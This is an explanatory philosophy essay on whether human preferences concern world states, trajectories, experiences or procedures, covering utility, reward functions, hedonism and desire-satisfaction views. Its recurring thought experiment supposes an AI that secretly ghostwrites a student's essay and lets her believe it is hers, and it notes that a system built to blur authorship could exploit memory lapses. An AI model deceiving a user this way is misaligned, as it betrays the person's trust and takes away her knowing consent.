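# Are human preferences about world states, trajectories, experiences or procedures?

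## What a preference can be about

Someone prefers one thing to another when she rates it higher. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists all use the notion of preference, but they disagree about what people compare. Most philosophers take the items to be propositions (ways things could be), while economists usually take them to be bundles of goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The difficulty with bundles of goods is that whether a person prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants a fire or a shelter, so she cares about what she can get with the wood. That might be a warm house by nightfall, the whole afternoon of chopping and carrying that ends in a fire, the feeling of warmth, or having made the fire herself. The set of items a person ranks is the domain of her preference, and these four items belong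 to different domains.

### The essay

A student must hand in an essay, and there are four ways it can go.

- A: An AI system coaches her, and she writes the essay.
- B: The AI writes the essay and says so.
- C: The AI writes the essay and lets her believe that it is her own.
- D: She writes alone and fails.

Suppose that A, B and C all end in the same text, word for word, with the same pass mark.

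Coaching like that in A is already common. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, followed 283 Estonian bachelor's students who collected AI feedback on their essays for a semester and judged it helpful more often than not. C is less contrived than it looks, because people remember what they have written less well than one would think. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, participants tried to identify the source of each idea and sentence. Compared with wholly unaided work, the odds of identifying an idea's source correctly were 95 percent lower when the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, and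 86 percent lower when the person had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence. Participants also overrated their own accuracy. Nobody was trying to fool them, and a mistake could as easily credit the AI with a human idea, but a system built to blur authorship would benefit from this ordinary forgetting.

A *world state* is how things stand at one time, whatever led there and whether or not anyone knows it. On the day the mark comes out, A, B and C are the same state if we consider only the text and the mark, and D is a worse one. The full state also includes what the student has learned and what she believes, so the three may still differ. It doesn't include the past, though it can contain traces of it, such as a chat log or a memory. If the log is deleted and the memory fades, you can't tell from the state who wrote the essay.

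A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of states and actions. Computer scientists also call this a *history*, but they sometimes use that word in a narrower sense. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on which goals a learning machine can pursue, defines a history as a sequence of observations and actions. The difference matters for C because the student's observations may contain no sign of the deception, while the trajectory of the world includes it whether she notices or not.

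An *experience* is how a person's life feels from the inside. C can feel exactly like A if she mistakes the AI's sentences for her own and seems to herself to work for the same number of hours. A *procedure* is the way a result is reached, including who decides, by what rule and with whose consent.

| | Text and mark | How it feels to her | Who chooses the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coached | Pass | Pride in her own work | She does, with advice |
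| B: openly ghostwritten | Same text, pass | She knows it is not hers | The AI, with her knowledge |
| C: secretly ghostwritten | Same text, pass | Same pride as in A | The AI, without her consent |
| D: alone | Different text, fail | Disappointment | She does |

The four domains overlap. A trajectory contains states, and a complete description of a state includes whatever anyone is feeling at that moment, because experiences happen in the world. A procedure is a feature of a trajectory, but the description of the trajectory has to include the rules in force as well as the events, because consent depends partly on what would have happened if the person had said no. It is therefore trivial to answer that people care about trajectories, since trajectories include the other three.

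The answer is uninformative because it excludes almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how a theorist can write any morally relevant fact about an act into its outcomes, for instance that the act involved a lie. "She passes" and "she passes by lying" then become separate outcomes, and a theory that seemed to be about results covers the means too. The same entry reports the worry that, with enough freedom in describing outcomes, any apparently irrational preference counts as rational, so nobody could fail to meet the theory's standard.

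Steven Byrnes's essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap her onion pizza for pineapple, another cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, another to swap mushroom back for pineapple, and so on. If she cares which pizza she ends up eating, she is wasting money. If she doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, she is buying cheap entertainment. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but her preference is about different things. Byrnes takes the general point from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who observed that any behaviour is optimal for some preference over whole histories.

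### Holding the rest fixed

A better question is which features of a trajectory still matter to people when the other features stay the same.

If two options differ in only one feature, and a person who understands this still prefers one of them, that feature matters to her in its own right. If she does not care which she gets, the feature matters to her, if at all, only because of what usually comes with it.

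The test is based on the idea that people value things for their characteristics. Dietrich and List, who work on the reasons behind preferences, trace this idea to Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 consumer theory. In their framework, some of the relevant properties belong to the option and others to the situation in which someone chooses it. For example, "the student decided" may be a fact about her situation that no one could learn by inspecting the essay.

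The coached essay (A) and the secretly ghostwritten one (C) have the same text, receive the same mark and leave the student feeling the same. If she still prefers A, neither the grade nor her pride can explain why. The reason could be that in C she has a false belief about who wrote the essay, or that nobody asked her. To separate these explanations, we can compare A with a version of C in which she agreed beforehand to be fooled and then forgot the agreement. She still has the false belief, but she consented, so missing consent cannot explain any remaining preference for A.

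The experimenter also has to hold learning constant, which requires measuring it rather than assuming that the coached student learns something and the ghostwritten student does not. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some students had AI access while they wrote an essay, and a week later all of them wrote without it. The rate of AI-generated text was 22.2 percentage points higher among students with access in the first essay, but only 0.7 points higher in the second. Yet the students who had had access knew more about the topic on a test, and explained and argued it more clearly in the unaided essay. This result is not direct evidence about fully ghostwritten essays.

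A participant who is told that the mark will be the same either way may not believe it. If she suspects that a ghostwritten essay will be discovered, her preference for A is partly a preference for safety. "The rest" also needs to be spelled out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, preferring a dog to a cat may mean preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog or, for someone who already has a cat, preferring both animals to the cat alone. A feature can also matter in one context and not in another. For example, someone may care about writing her own essay, but few people would mind who worded their parking application.

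D differs from C in mark, feeling and procedure, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one feature, but it can show how much weight a feature carries. A student who would rather fail on her own than pass as in C values honest authorship, or having her own say in the matter, more than the mark and the pride combined.

Researchers have tried to apply this test in very different experiments. Some ask people whether they would plug into an imaginary machine that supplies any experience they like. Others pay participants the same whoever makes the decision, and check whether they still want to make it. Each experiment is only as good as its success in keeping everything else fixed, both in the design and in the participants' minds.

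### Choosing, preferring and faring well

What the student chooses, what she prefers on reflection, and what is good for her are different questions, so their right answers can differ. At two in the morning, with the deadline at nine, she picks B. Asked on a calm afternoon, she says she would rather have had A. Her teacher thinks D, with a second attempt in spring, would have done her more good than either.

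*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by what people choose, without reference to mental states. Few economists went that far, but many still infer preferences from observed choices.

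The preferences an observer infers from someone's choices depend on how the observer describes the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna turns down an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. An observer who describes the options only as fruit will record inconsistent tastes. Erna is being polite, and she prefers leaving the last piece to taking it. Choices also depend on beliefs, so a student may choose B because she wrongly thinks the course allows it.

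Some preferences don't correspond to any possible choice. People have preferences about which lottery ticket will win, though nobody gets to pick the winner. Similarly, the student cannot knowingly choose C, the secretly ghostwritten essay, because knowing would turn it into B. Her choices therefore can't show where she ranks C. We have to describe it to her, ask, and rely on her answer, which a strict follower of Samuelson would be reluctant to do.

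Reflection needs a standard, and philosophers have tried to provide one. Richard Arneson's 1989 standard counts the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors in reasoning. It is attractive but hard to use, because there is no easy way to infer these preferences from the ones a person actually has.

Well-being is what is good for a person. One family of views ties it to material conditions, another to the fulfilment of wishes, and another to states of mind such as happiness. Only the view about wishes measures well-being by preferences in the everyday sense, and even then imperfectly, because people want many things that have little to do with their own good. A student may refuse B because it would be unfair to her classmates, knowing that the refusal will leave her worse off. A set of preferences that explains all her choices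 has to include this one, which a measure of her well-being should leave out. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is therefore doubtful that anyone can tie preference closely to both choice and well-being. Ratings need the same care as choices. About a tenth of the students studied by Karjus and colleagues called the AI's feedback unhelpful, and more did so towards the end of the semester, but they were judging the feedback, not how much it had taught them.

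### Utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to each item in a domain, with higher numbers for preferred items. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, so 1, 2, 3 represents a ranking as well as 1, 2, 300. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, so maximising utility meant maximising a kind of experience. This older meaning still causes confusion. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that social scientists should settle for rankings. In the modern sense, an item has high utility if it ranks high in someone's preferences, even if it is unpleasant.

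To say how much better one item is than another takes more than a ranking. The standard device is a lottery, an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory uses holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, and offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets the number 3/4. That is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

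EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

Bangkok's number here is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The starting point and the unit are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. For the same reason, the numbers do not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers can have identical numbers even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

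John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person's preferences over lotteries fit this pattern exactly when they meet four conditions.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana counts as indifference, but having no view about them violates completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always meet this condition. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good.

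A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever she rates A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also rates A at least as high as C.

*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same probability, doesn't change how a person ranks them. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, if both coins have the same chance of heads.

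*Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people object that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, but they accept a small chance of death when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Independence is the condition people are best known for violating, in a case Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of the same people prefer a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. In each pair, 66 of the tickets pay the same under both options. Independence requires people to ignore those tickets, which makes the two choices identical.

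A common defence is that the outcomes were badly described. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars involves regret that winning nothing in the second pair does not. Including the regret in the outcome removes the inconsistency, but a suitable description could remove any other inconsistency too. The four conditions don't prevent this, because they apply to whatever the theorist lists as outcomes, whether world states, feelings or, as in Bowling and colleagues' work, whole histories. The test of holding the rest fixed partly limits what can be added, since it admits a feature to the description if people's preferences respond to that feature alone.

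A reward function works at a smaller scale. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The function scores each step of the agent's behaviour, and the designers train the agent to collect a high total. In the basic form the utility of a trajectory is just the sum of its rewards:

U = R(state 1, action 1) + R(state 2, action 2) + …

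Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 come to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. With a factor of 1, the total is the plain sum.

A utility function over trajectories can score the student's week as a whole, while a reward function scores each step and adds up the results. If the only reward comes with the mark on the last day, the coached essay, the openly ghostwritten one and the secretly ghostwritten one earn the same total. Rewards for steps in the writing could give them different totals if the description of each step includes who is choosing the words and what the student has agreed to.

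## Experiences: the hedonist view

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. "Pleasure" here means any experience that feels good, including the satisfaction of finishing a proof, and "pain" means any that feels bad. If the secretly ghostwritten essay (C) and the coached one (A) feel the same to the student, at the time and for the rest of her life, a hedonist will say they are equally good for her.

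Hedonism is the best-known mental-state view. On such views, only how a life feels from the inside directly affects well-being, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains. Winning a Nobel Prize can make a life go better, but only because of the experiences it brings. Other mental-state theorists think it matters whether a person believes she is getting what she wants, even if the belief is false.

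### Bentham and Sidgwick

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by calling pain and pleasure humanity's "two sovereign masters", which settle what people ought to do and what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism separates these claims. Ethical hedonists believe only pleasure has worth. Psychological hedonists believe people always pursue pleasure or relief from pain. Someone can accept ethical hedonism and reject psychological hedonism, because people may want things that do them no good. Evidence about preferences therefore bears directly only on psychological hedonism.

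Bentham wanted lawmakers to be able to measure pleasures. He listed four things that affect the value of a pleasure to one person: its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Certainty can be treated as a probability, as in expected utility. Nearness is harder to defend, since an hour of toothache next year will hurt as much as the same hour today. If nearness is left out, the value of a sure pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration.

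A century later, in *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick first asked readers to consider the things people call good, such as knowledge or freedom, without any of the feelings that accompany or result from them. What remained did not seem to him worth wanting for its own sake. He then compared ordinary judgements and found that people praise these things roughly to the extent that they produce happiness. Hedonists can thus explain why friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on other philosophers' lists of goods.

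Hedonists can also offer a common measure for comparing different goods. Suppose a scientist must choose between a better laboratory abroad and living near old friends. If knowledge and friendship are separate goods, she needs a way to weigh one against the other, and there is no accepted way to do so. A hedonist would ask only which life will feel better, though the answer is hard to predict.

G. E. Moore attacked the first part of Sidgwick's argument in his chapter *Hedonism*, arguing that a thing worthless by itself may still add value to a whole that contains it. Friendship that nobody feels may be worth nothing, but warm feelings towards a real friend may be worth more than the same feelings towards an impostor. To answer Moore, Sidgwick would have to remove the friend and keep the feeling, instead of removing the feeling as he does. The comparison of A with C does this by keeping the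 student's pride and removing her authorship. The second part of the argument has a different weakness, since friendship may please people partly because they already think it good.

In *Hedonism reconsidered*, Roger Crisp (2006) asked philosophers to take hedonism seriously again after its long decline. Accomplishment and authenticity strongly seem to matter in themselves, but Crisp argues, as *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) reconstructs him, that evolution can explain why people tend to value both. This casts some doubt on whether they have any value beyond enjoyment. But evolution also explains why pleasure appeals to us, since it keeps animals eating energy-rich food. A hedonist therefore needs a reason to trust the impression that pleasure is good while distrusting the impression that accomplishment and authenticity are good in themselves. One reason may be that people know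 the goodness of pleasure directly, by feeling it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick's utilitarianism, also make an evolutionary argument, in their case against egoism. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, replies that the principle of impartial benevolence is just as vulnerable to this argument. Hedonists therefore disagree about how much such arguments can prove.

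### What never touches the mind

According to Ben Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), the best reason to be a hedonist is the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. People who reject it must allow for benefits that nobody notices. For example, if fulfilled wishes are good for a person even when she doesn't know about them, her life improves when her team wins a match she never hears about.

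Bramble defends the experience requirement with an argument about death. If fame or success could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, he argues, it could benefit her after she died, but nothing benefits the dead. Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson despaired at the neglect of their work and became famous only after they died. If that fame had been good for them, Bramble says, their lives would not have been so unfortunate, and he thinks they plainly were.

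Bramble admits that the argument isn't decisive, because posthumous benefits might exist but be small, though he sees no principled reason why they would be small. An opponent can also say that only a living person can receive a benefit. Bramble then asks why being alive should matter if a benefit doesn't have to affect the person's experience, and a defender of unnoticed benefits needs to answer this question.

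The requirement also excludes the compromise view that fame is good for people if they enjoy it. Suppose the public forgets a singer while she is at sea, but she never finds out and goes on enjoying what she takes to be her fame. On the compromise view, she has lost something good even though her experience has not changed.

Many people find it hard to believe what hedonism implies about undiscovered betrayals. Suppose a woman's friend reads her letters aloud at parties to make people laugh. She never learns of it, the friend is as warm to her as ever, and she dies believing in the friendship. A hedonist can call the friend's conduct disgraceful, but must say that it did the woman no harm. Bramble doubts that anyone could keep up such a pretence for long without making the victim's experiences worse, and he says the same of a businessman whose family only pretends to love him. He may be right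 about most betrayals, but hedonists must still say there is no harm in the rare case where the betrayal doesn't affect the victim's experiences.

### What makes an experience a pleasure

Sidgwick took ultimate good to be "desirable consciousness" and then asked whether that was the same as pleasure. The answer depends on what pleasure is. On a *felt-quality* theory, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. On an *attitude* theory, it is a pleasure because the person has a certain attitude towards it, such as wanting it to continue. Bramble thinks attitude theorists have the explanation backwards, since people hate headaches because they hurt.

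The main objection to felt-quality theories is that pleasures have no feeling in common. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, Fred Feldman (1997) denies that there is a feeling of pleasure itself. Elsewhere he compares the drowsy warmth of lying on a beach with the cold shock of a beer on a hot day. An attitude theorist can easily explain that both are pleasures because the person likes them.

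Crisp defends the felt-quality view with an analogy to colour, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons and the Good* discusses. Red and blue look different, yet both are colours without sharing an extra ingredient of colouredness. Similarly, experiences might feel good in different ways. Bramble replies that people observe their own experience badly. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator that whines for so long that its owner stops noticing. When the compressor cuts out, the owner notices the silence and a headache. If the owner can miss something so unpleasant, people can also miss a feeling common to all pleasures. This reply helps the theory but makes pleasure harder to measure, because measuring it usually requires asking people how they feel.

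The choice between the theories matters for the experience requirement. If wanting a sensation makes it a pleasure, a person's well-being could rise because she started wanting a sensation, even though it felt exactly the same as before. An attitude theorist may answer that wanting has a feeling of its own. But then all pleasures would share that feeling, and comparing the beach with the beer would no longer count against felt-quality theories.

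Bramble thinks an enjoyment can also be good for someone who doesn't want it. He imagines Tom, a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles and is horrified to catch himself enjoying "Please Please Me". Bramble thinks the enjoyment makes Tom's life better in one respect, even if the annoyance outweighs it. An attitude theorist has to say that some part of Tom wants the feeling, or deny that he is enjoying himself.

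### Adding up the moments

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) propose a theory that revives Bentham's intensity and duration. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience feels. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, which is roughly what utility means today. To show the difference, they describe a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between them. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility despite very different experienced utilities. People with healthy memories can make a similar mistake when they remember an episode as better or worse than it felt.

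The basic measurement is *instant utility*, the pleasure or distress of a single moment. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would record it continuously. Researchers have since used cruder methods, such as asking hospital patients to rate their discomfort every minute during a procedure. *Total utility* is the sum of instant utility over time.

Suppose someone has two free hours and rates her feelings from −5 to +5, with 0 as neutral. If she goes for a walk, the first hour will feel like +2, the next half hour, which is steep, like −1, and the last half hour, with the view, like +4. If she stays at home and watches a film, she will feel +1.5 throughout.

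Walk: (1 × 2) + (½ × −1) + (½ × 4) = 3.5

Film: 2 × 1.5 = 3

The walk has the higher total utility. If she dreads the hill and chooses the film, the film has the higher decision utility.

Kahneman and colleagues set out the assumptions that permit this sum. Adding a neutral stretch of time must leave the total unchanged, so the scale needs a real zero. Making a moment feel better must never lower the total. Replacing one stretch with a better one must always improve the whole, whatever comes before or after it. With some technical conditions, they proved that these three assumptions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by a sum of the form

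total = value of moment 1 × its length + value of moment 2 × its length + …

For feelings that change continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The value of a moment never falls as the reported feeling rises, but it may not equal the reported number. If the view she rated +4 is worth only 2.5, and her other ratings are accurate, the walk's total is 2 − 0.5 + 1.25 = 2.75, which is less than the film's. Adding the raw ratings also assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal differences in feeling.

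The sum also gives an hour the same weight whenever it comes, as a sum of undiscounted rewards does, so reordering the rated moments does not change the total. Earlier events can still affect how later ones feel, but the ratings made at the time must already reflect this. A strenuous walk, for example, is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. The scale must also mean the same thing on every occasion, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that it would in both infancy and adulthood.

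*Back to Kahneman* (2024) questions how often both of these conditions hold. The ratings have to capture everything relevant about a moment, and an episode has to be independent of any others it might be combined with.

Bramble rejects simple summing for a different reason. He thinks a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to a person's life, though it may put her in a better mood for other things. On the summing view, the hundredth identical cup of coffee adds as much as the first if it feels as good. Bramble uses his view to explain why a man who spends decades on the same bodily pleasures in a pigsty is not well off, however long he lives. In a 2018 book he went further and denied that anyone is well or badly off at a particular time, which would leave no momentary well-being to add up. Bradley objects in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* that it makes sense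 to say that a life starts badly and gets better.

Kahneman and colleagues intend their method for cases where someone has already decided that experience is what matters. The method cannot show that this decision was right, and they do not endorse Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain are people's only masters.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. They wrote 13 scenarios with two options each, though no group saw them all. One scenario offered a choice between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which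 would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Some answered only one of these questions, so the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

Choice and expected happiness matched 83 percent of the time on average, and the mismatches mostly went in one direction. In the job scenario, 23 percent of the students with a view about happiness expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while 1 percent did the reverse. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting happiness. In the choice between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent of the students who expected one fruit to make them happier chose the other. But in the choice between following an interest and a practical career, 35 percent expected the interest to make them happier and chose the career.

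The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in how strongly they favoured an option. The other eleven aspects together explained 21 percent, and all twelve explained 41 percent. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status still helped to predict choices when happiness was held constant.

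The 83 percent is weaker support for psychological hedonism than it looks. People who care about purpose, family and happiness will usually choose the happier option if all three favour it, so a match doesn't show which of the three motivated them. Varying the terms of the choice uncovers more mismatches. When the researchers offered some Denver patients three different incomes as the alternative to a lasting legacy, an average of 12 percent gave mismatched answers at each income. Among those who responded consistently to rising pay, 22 percent gave a mismatched answer for at least one income.

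Some of the mismatches may come from the survey itself. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 points when different people did. All the choices were also hypothetical. But only 7 percent of the students called their mismatches mistakes, although 23 percent expected to regret them.

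A hedonist about well-being can accept these results and say that people sometimes choose against their own good, or for the good of their families. Economists who favour measuring experience have a related explanation for bad choices, which is that people underestimate how well they adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (Kahneman and Sugden 2005). Such errors can explain why a choice fails to make someone happy, but not why she chooses an option she expects to make her less happy.

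In a small follow-up, Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the students whether they would rather live in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. More students chose the freedoms despite expecting to be happier without them than rejected the freedoms despite expecting to be happier with them. According to the UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the team's later work also suggests that even very well-informed people don't always put happiness first.

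## States of the world: desire-satisfaction and objective-list views

Desire-satisfaction and objective-list theories both start from the idea that a person's good may include more than how her life feels. If it does, she may knowingly give up happiness for her family or a sense of purpose without acting against her own good. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into hedonism and these two kinds, a division most philosophers of well-being still use. Desire-satisfaction theories, also called desire-fulfilment theories, hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for her and others bad, whatever she wants.

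### Getting what you want

The simplest desire-satisfaction view holds that it is good in itself for a person when something she wants is the case, and bad in itself when it is not. Most proponents add that the benefit or harm is larger when the desire is stronger. Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), explains that the desired thing only has to happen. The person does not have to find out about it or feel satisfied, and a false belief that it has happened does not count. Nearly everyone restricts the view to things a person wants for their own sake. If a woman wants snow in the mountains only for a skiing trip that she then has to cancel, the snow does not benefit her.

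Suppose the student in the essay case wants three things for their own sake: to pass (strength 5), to be the author of her essay (4), and not to be deceived about who wrote it (3). Each satisfied desire adds its strength to her total, and each unsatisfied one subtracts it.

A, coached: 5 + 4 + 3 = 12

B, openly ghostwritten: 5 − 4 + 3 = 4

C, secretly ghostwritten: 5 − 4 − 3 = −2

D, alone: −5 + 4 + 3 = 2

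A and C, which a hedonist would rate equally, are 14 points apart here, and the whole gap comes from facts she never learns.

Philosophers call the desire-satisfaction view a "state of the world" theory, in contrast to mental-state views. Despite the name, it covers more than world states, because it includes any fact that someone can want. A widow may want her husband to have been faithful, a composer may want orchestras to play her symphony in a hundred years, and a voter may want an honest count even if a crooked one would elect the same candidate. These desires concern the past, the future and a procedure. People also want to feel well, so the theory covers experiences too. On this view, whether a procedure affects someone's well-being depends on whether that person wants it for its own sake.

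Economists had a practical reason to adopt the view. As Heathwood recounts, Arthur Pigou still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and proposed to measure them indirectly, through desires and the money people attach to them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated getting what one prefers as welfare itself. Philosophers have a different reason, which is that it is hard to believe something can benefit a person who sees nothing attractive in it, even when she is rational and knows all about it. The view can also explain why knowledge and friendship look like universal goods, since nearly everyone wants them.

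### Desires about strangers

Parfit thought that the simple view counts too many desires as relevant to a person's well-being. He imagines meeting a stranger (on a train, in most later versions) who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger has recovered. On the simple view the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Shelly Kagan gives a starker example, in which someone hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime and the hope turns out to be true.

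Parfit repairs the view by counting only desires about one's own life. He imagines himself as an exile who can never get news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for him, because his wish that they fare well is about them. But if their lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in bringing them up, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Facts that a person never learns can therefore still affect whether the desires that count are fulfilled. The secretly ghostwritten essay still scores −2, since all three of the student's desires are about her own life.

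In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood objects that this restriction excludes too many desires. A fan's wish for her team to win is not about her own life, but it can matter to her as much as wishes that are, and a victory seems good for her. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a paper on when fulfilled desires benefit people, adds that the restriction also lets in too many. In its example, an author under a repressive regime wants above all for others in his field to read his book. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad, where it is a success, but the author never learns of this. His desire is about his own life, yet he seems to gain no more than Parfit gains from the stranger's recovery.

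Both objections suggest that it matters whether the person finds out. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) builds this into the theory. On this version, a person gains when she wants something for its own sake and believes, at the same time, that it is so. Parfit would gain on hearing of the cure, and the fan gains when she sees the result. The belief can be false, so C now scores 12, the same as A, because the student in C believes that she passed, wrote the essay and was not deceived. The domain now includes only states of mind, and Heathwood acknowledges that his theory is no longer about the state of the world.

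He also argues that the repaired view is a form of hedonism. On his account, taking pleasure in something just is wanting it for its own sake while believing that it is the case. He tests the account on a sugary cereal he had loved as a child. He wanted it again, but he hated the first mouthful, and it ended his desire. He therefore never wanted the taste while he was having it, so the case does not show that someone can get what he wants without pleasure. He had not wanted a shoulder massage before his wife surprised him with one, but he wanted the sensation as soon as he felt it. If the account is right, a sum of believed satisfactions is also a sum of pleasures. People who think an undiscovered affair harms the betrayed spouse will have to reject the repaired view, as they reject hedonism.

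*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* keeps the world in the domain by requiring that a person wants something, that it is so, and that she is aware of this, all at the same time. Suppose one person's desires have all come true but she believes, on misleading evidence, that none has, while another person believes that all of hers have come true when none has. According to the paper, neither is well off, because people benefit from the combination of a fact and their awareness of it. In C, the student can gain from the pass, which is real and which she knows about, but not from an authorship she only imagines.

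The paper argues against relying on belief alone because self-deception would then often be the easiest way to improve a life. Its argument for requiring awareness is less secure. It claims that someone who denies the requirement should gladly accept a dollar to forget that all her desires have come true. But most people also want to know whether their desires have come true, and forgetting would frustrate that desire. The paper responds with the example of a dog that wants its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it cannot want to know, yet it seems no better off until it finds the owner.

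### Desires that outlive the person

If facts that a person never learns can affect her well-being, facts after her death may do so too. Suppose that the lives of the exile's children go badly only after he has died. Parfit asks why his death should make a difference. The exile wanted to be a successful parent, and dying did not cancel that desire. His death only guarantees that he will never know, which is irrelevant on this view. Bramble argues in the opposite direction, from the claim that nothing benefits the dead to hedonism. Both philosophers deny that being alive makes a difference by itself. They disagree about whether it is harder to believe that events after death can affect a person's well-being or that facts she never learns cannot.

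On Parfit's view, events after a person's death can affect how well her life went, so nobody can work this out on the day she dies. Mark Overvold, writing in 1980, ruled out such effects by counting only desires for things that can be so at a given time only if the person exists at that time. This excludes desires for fame after death and for the stranger's cure. An awareness requirement also excludes posthumous events, although on Heathwood's version it is good for someone to believe, while she is alive, that others will respect her wishes about her burial.

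The living have past desires too. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and dreading it when the day comes. It seems better for him to stay on the ground, however long he held the old desire. But if past desires don't count, people cannot benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes. One way to separate the cases is to say that he wanted to skydive only if he still wanted to when the day came, whereas people want a decent burial without any such condition. Dale Dorsey proposes instead that fulfilling a past desire benefits the person retroactively, at the time she had it.

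### Mistaken and shrunken desires

People also want things that are bad for them. In one of Heathwood's examples, he longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard response, which Sidgwick set out but did not finally accept, is to count only the desires a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. Those facts must not include facts about what is good for her, since the theory is supposed to explain that.

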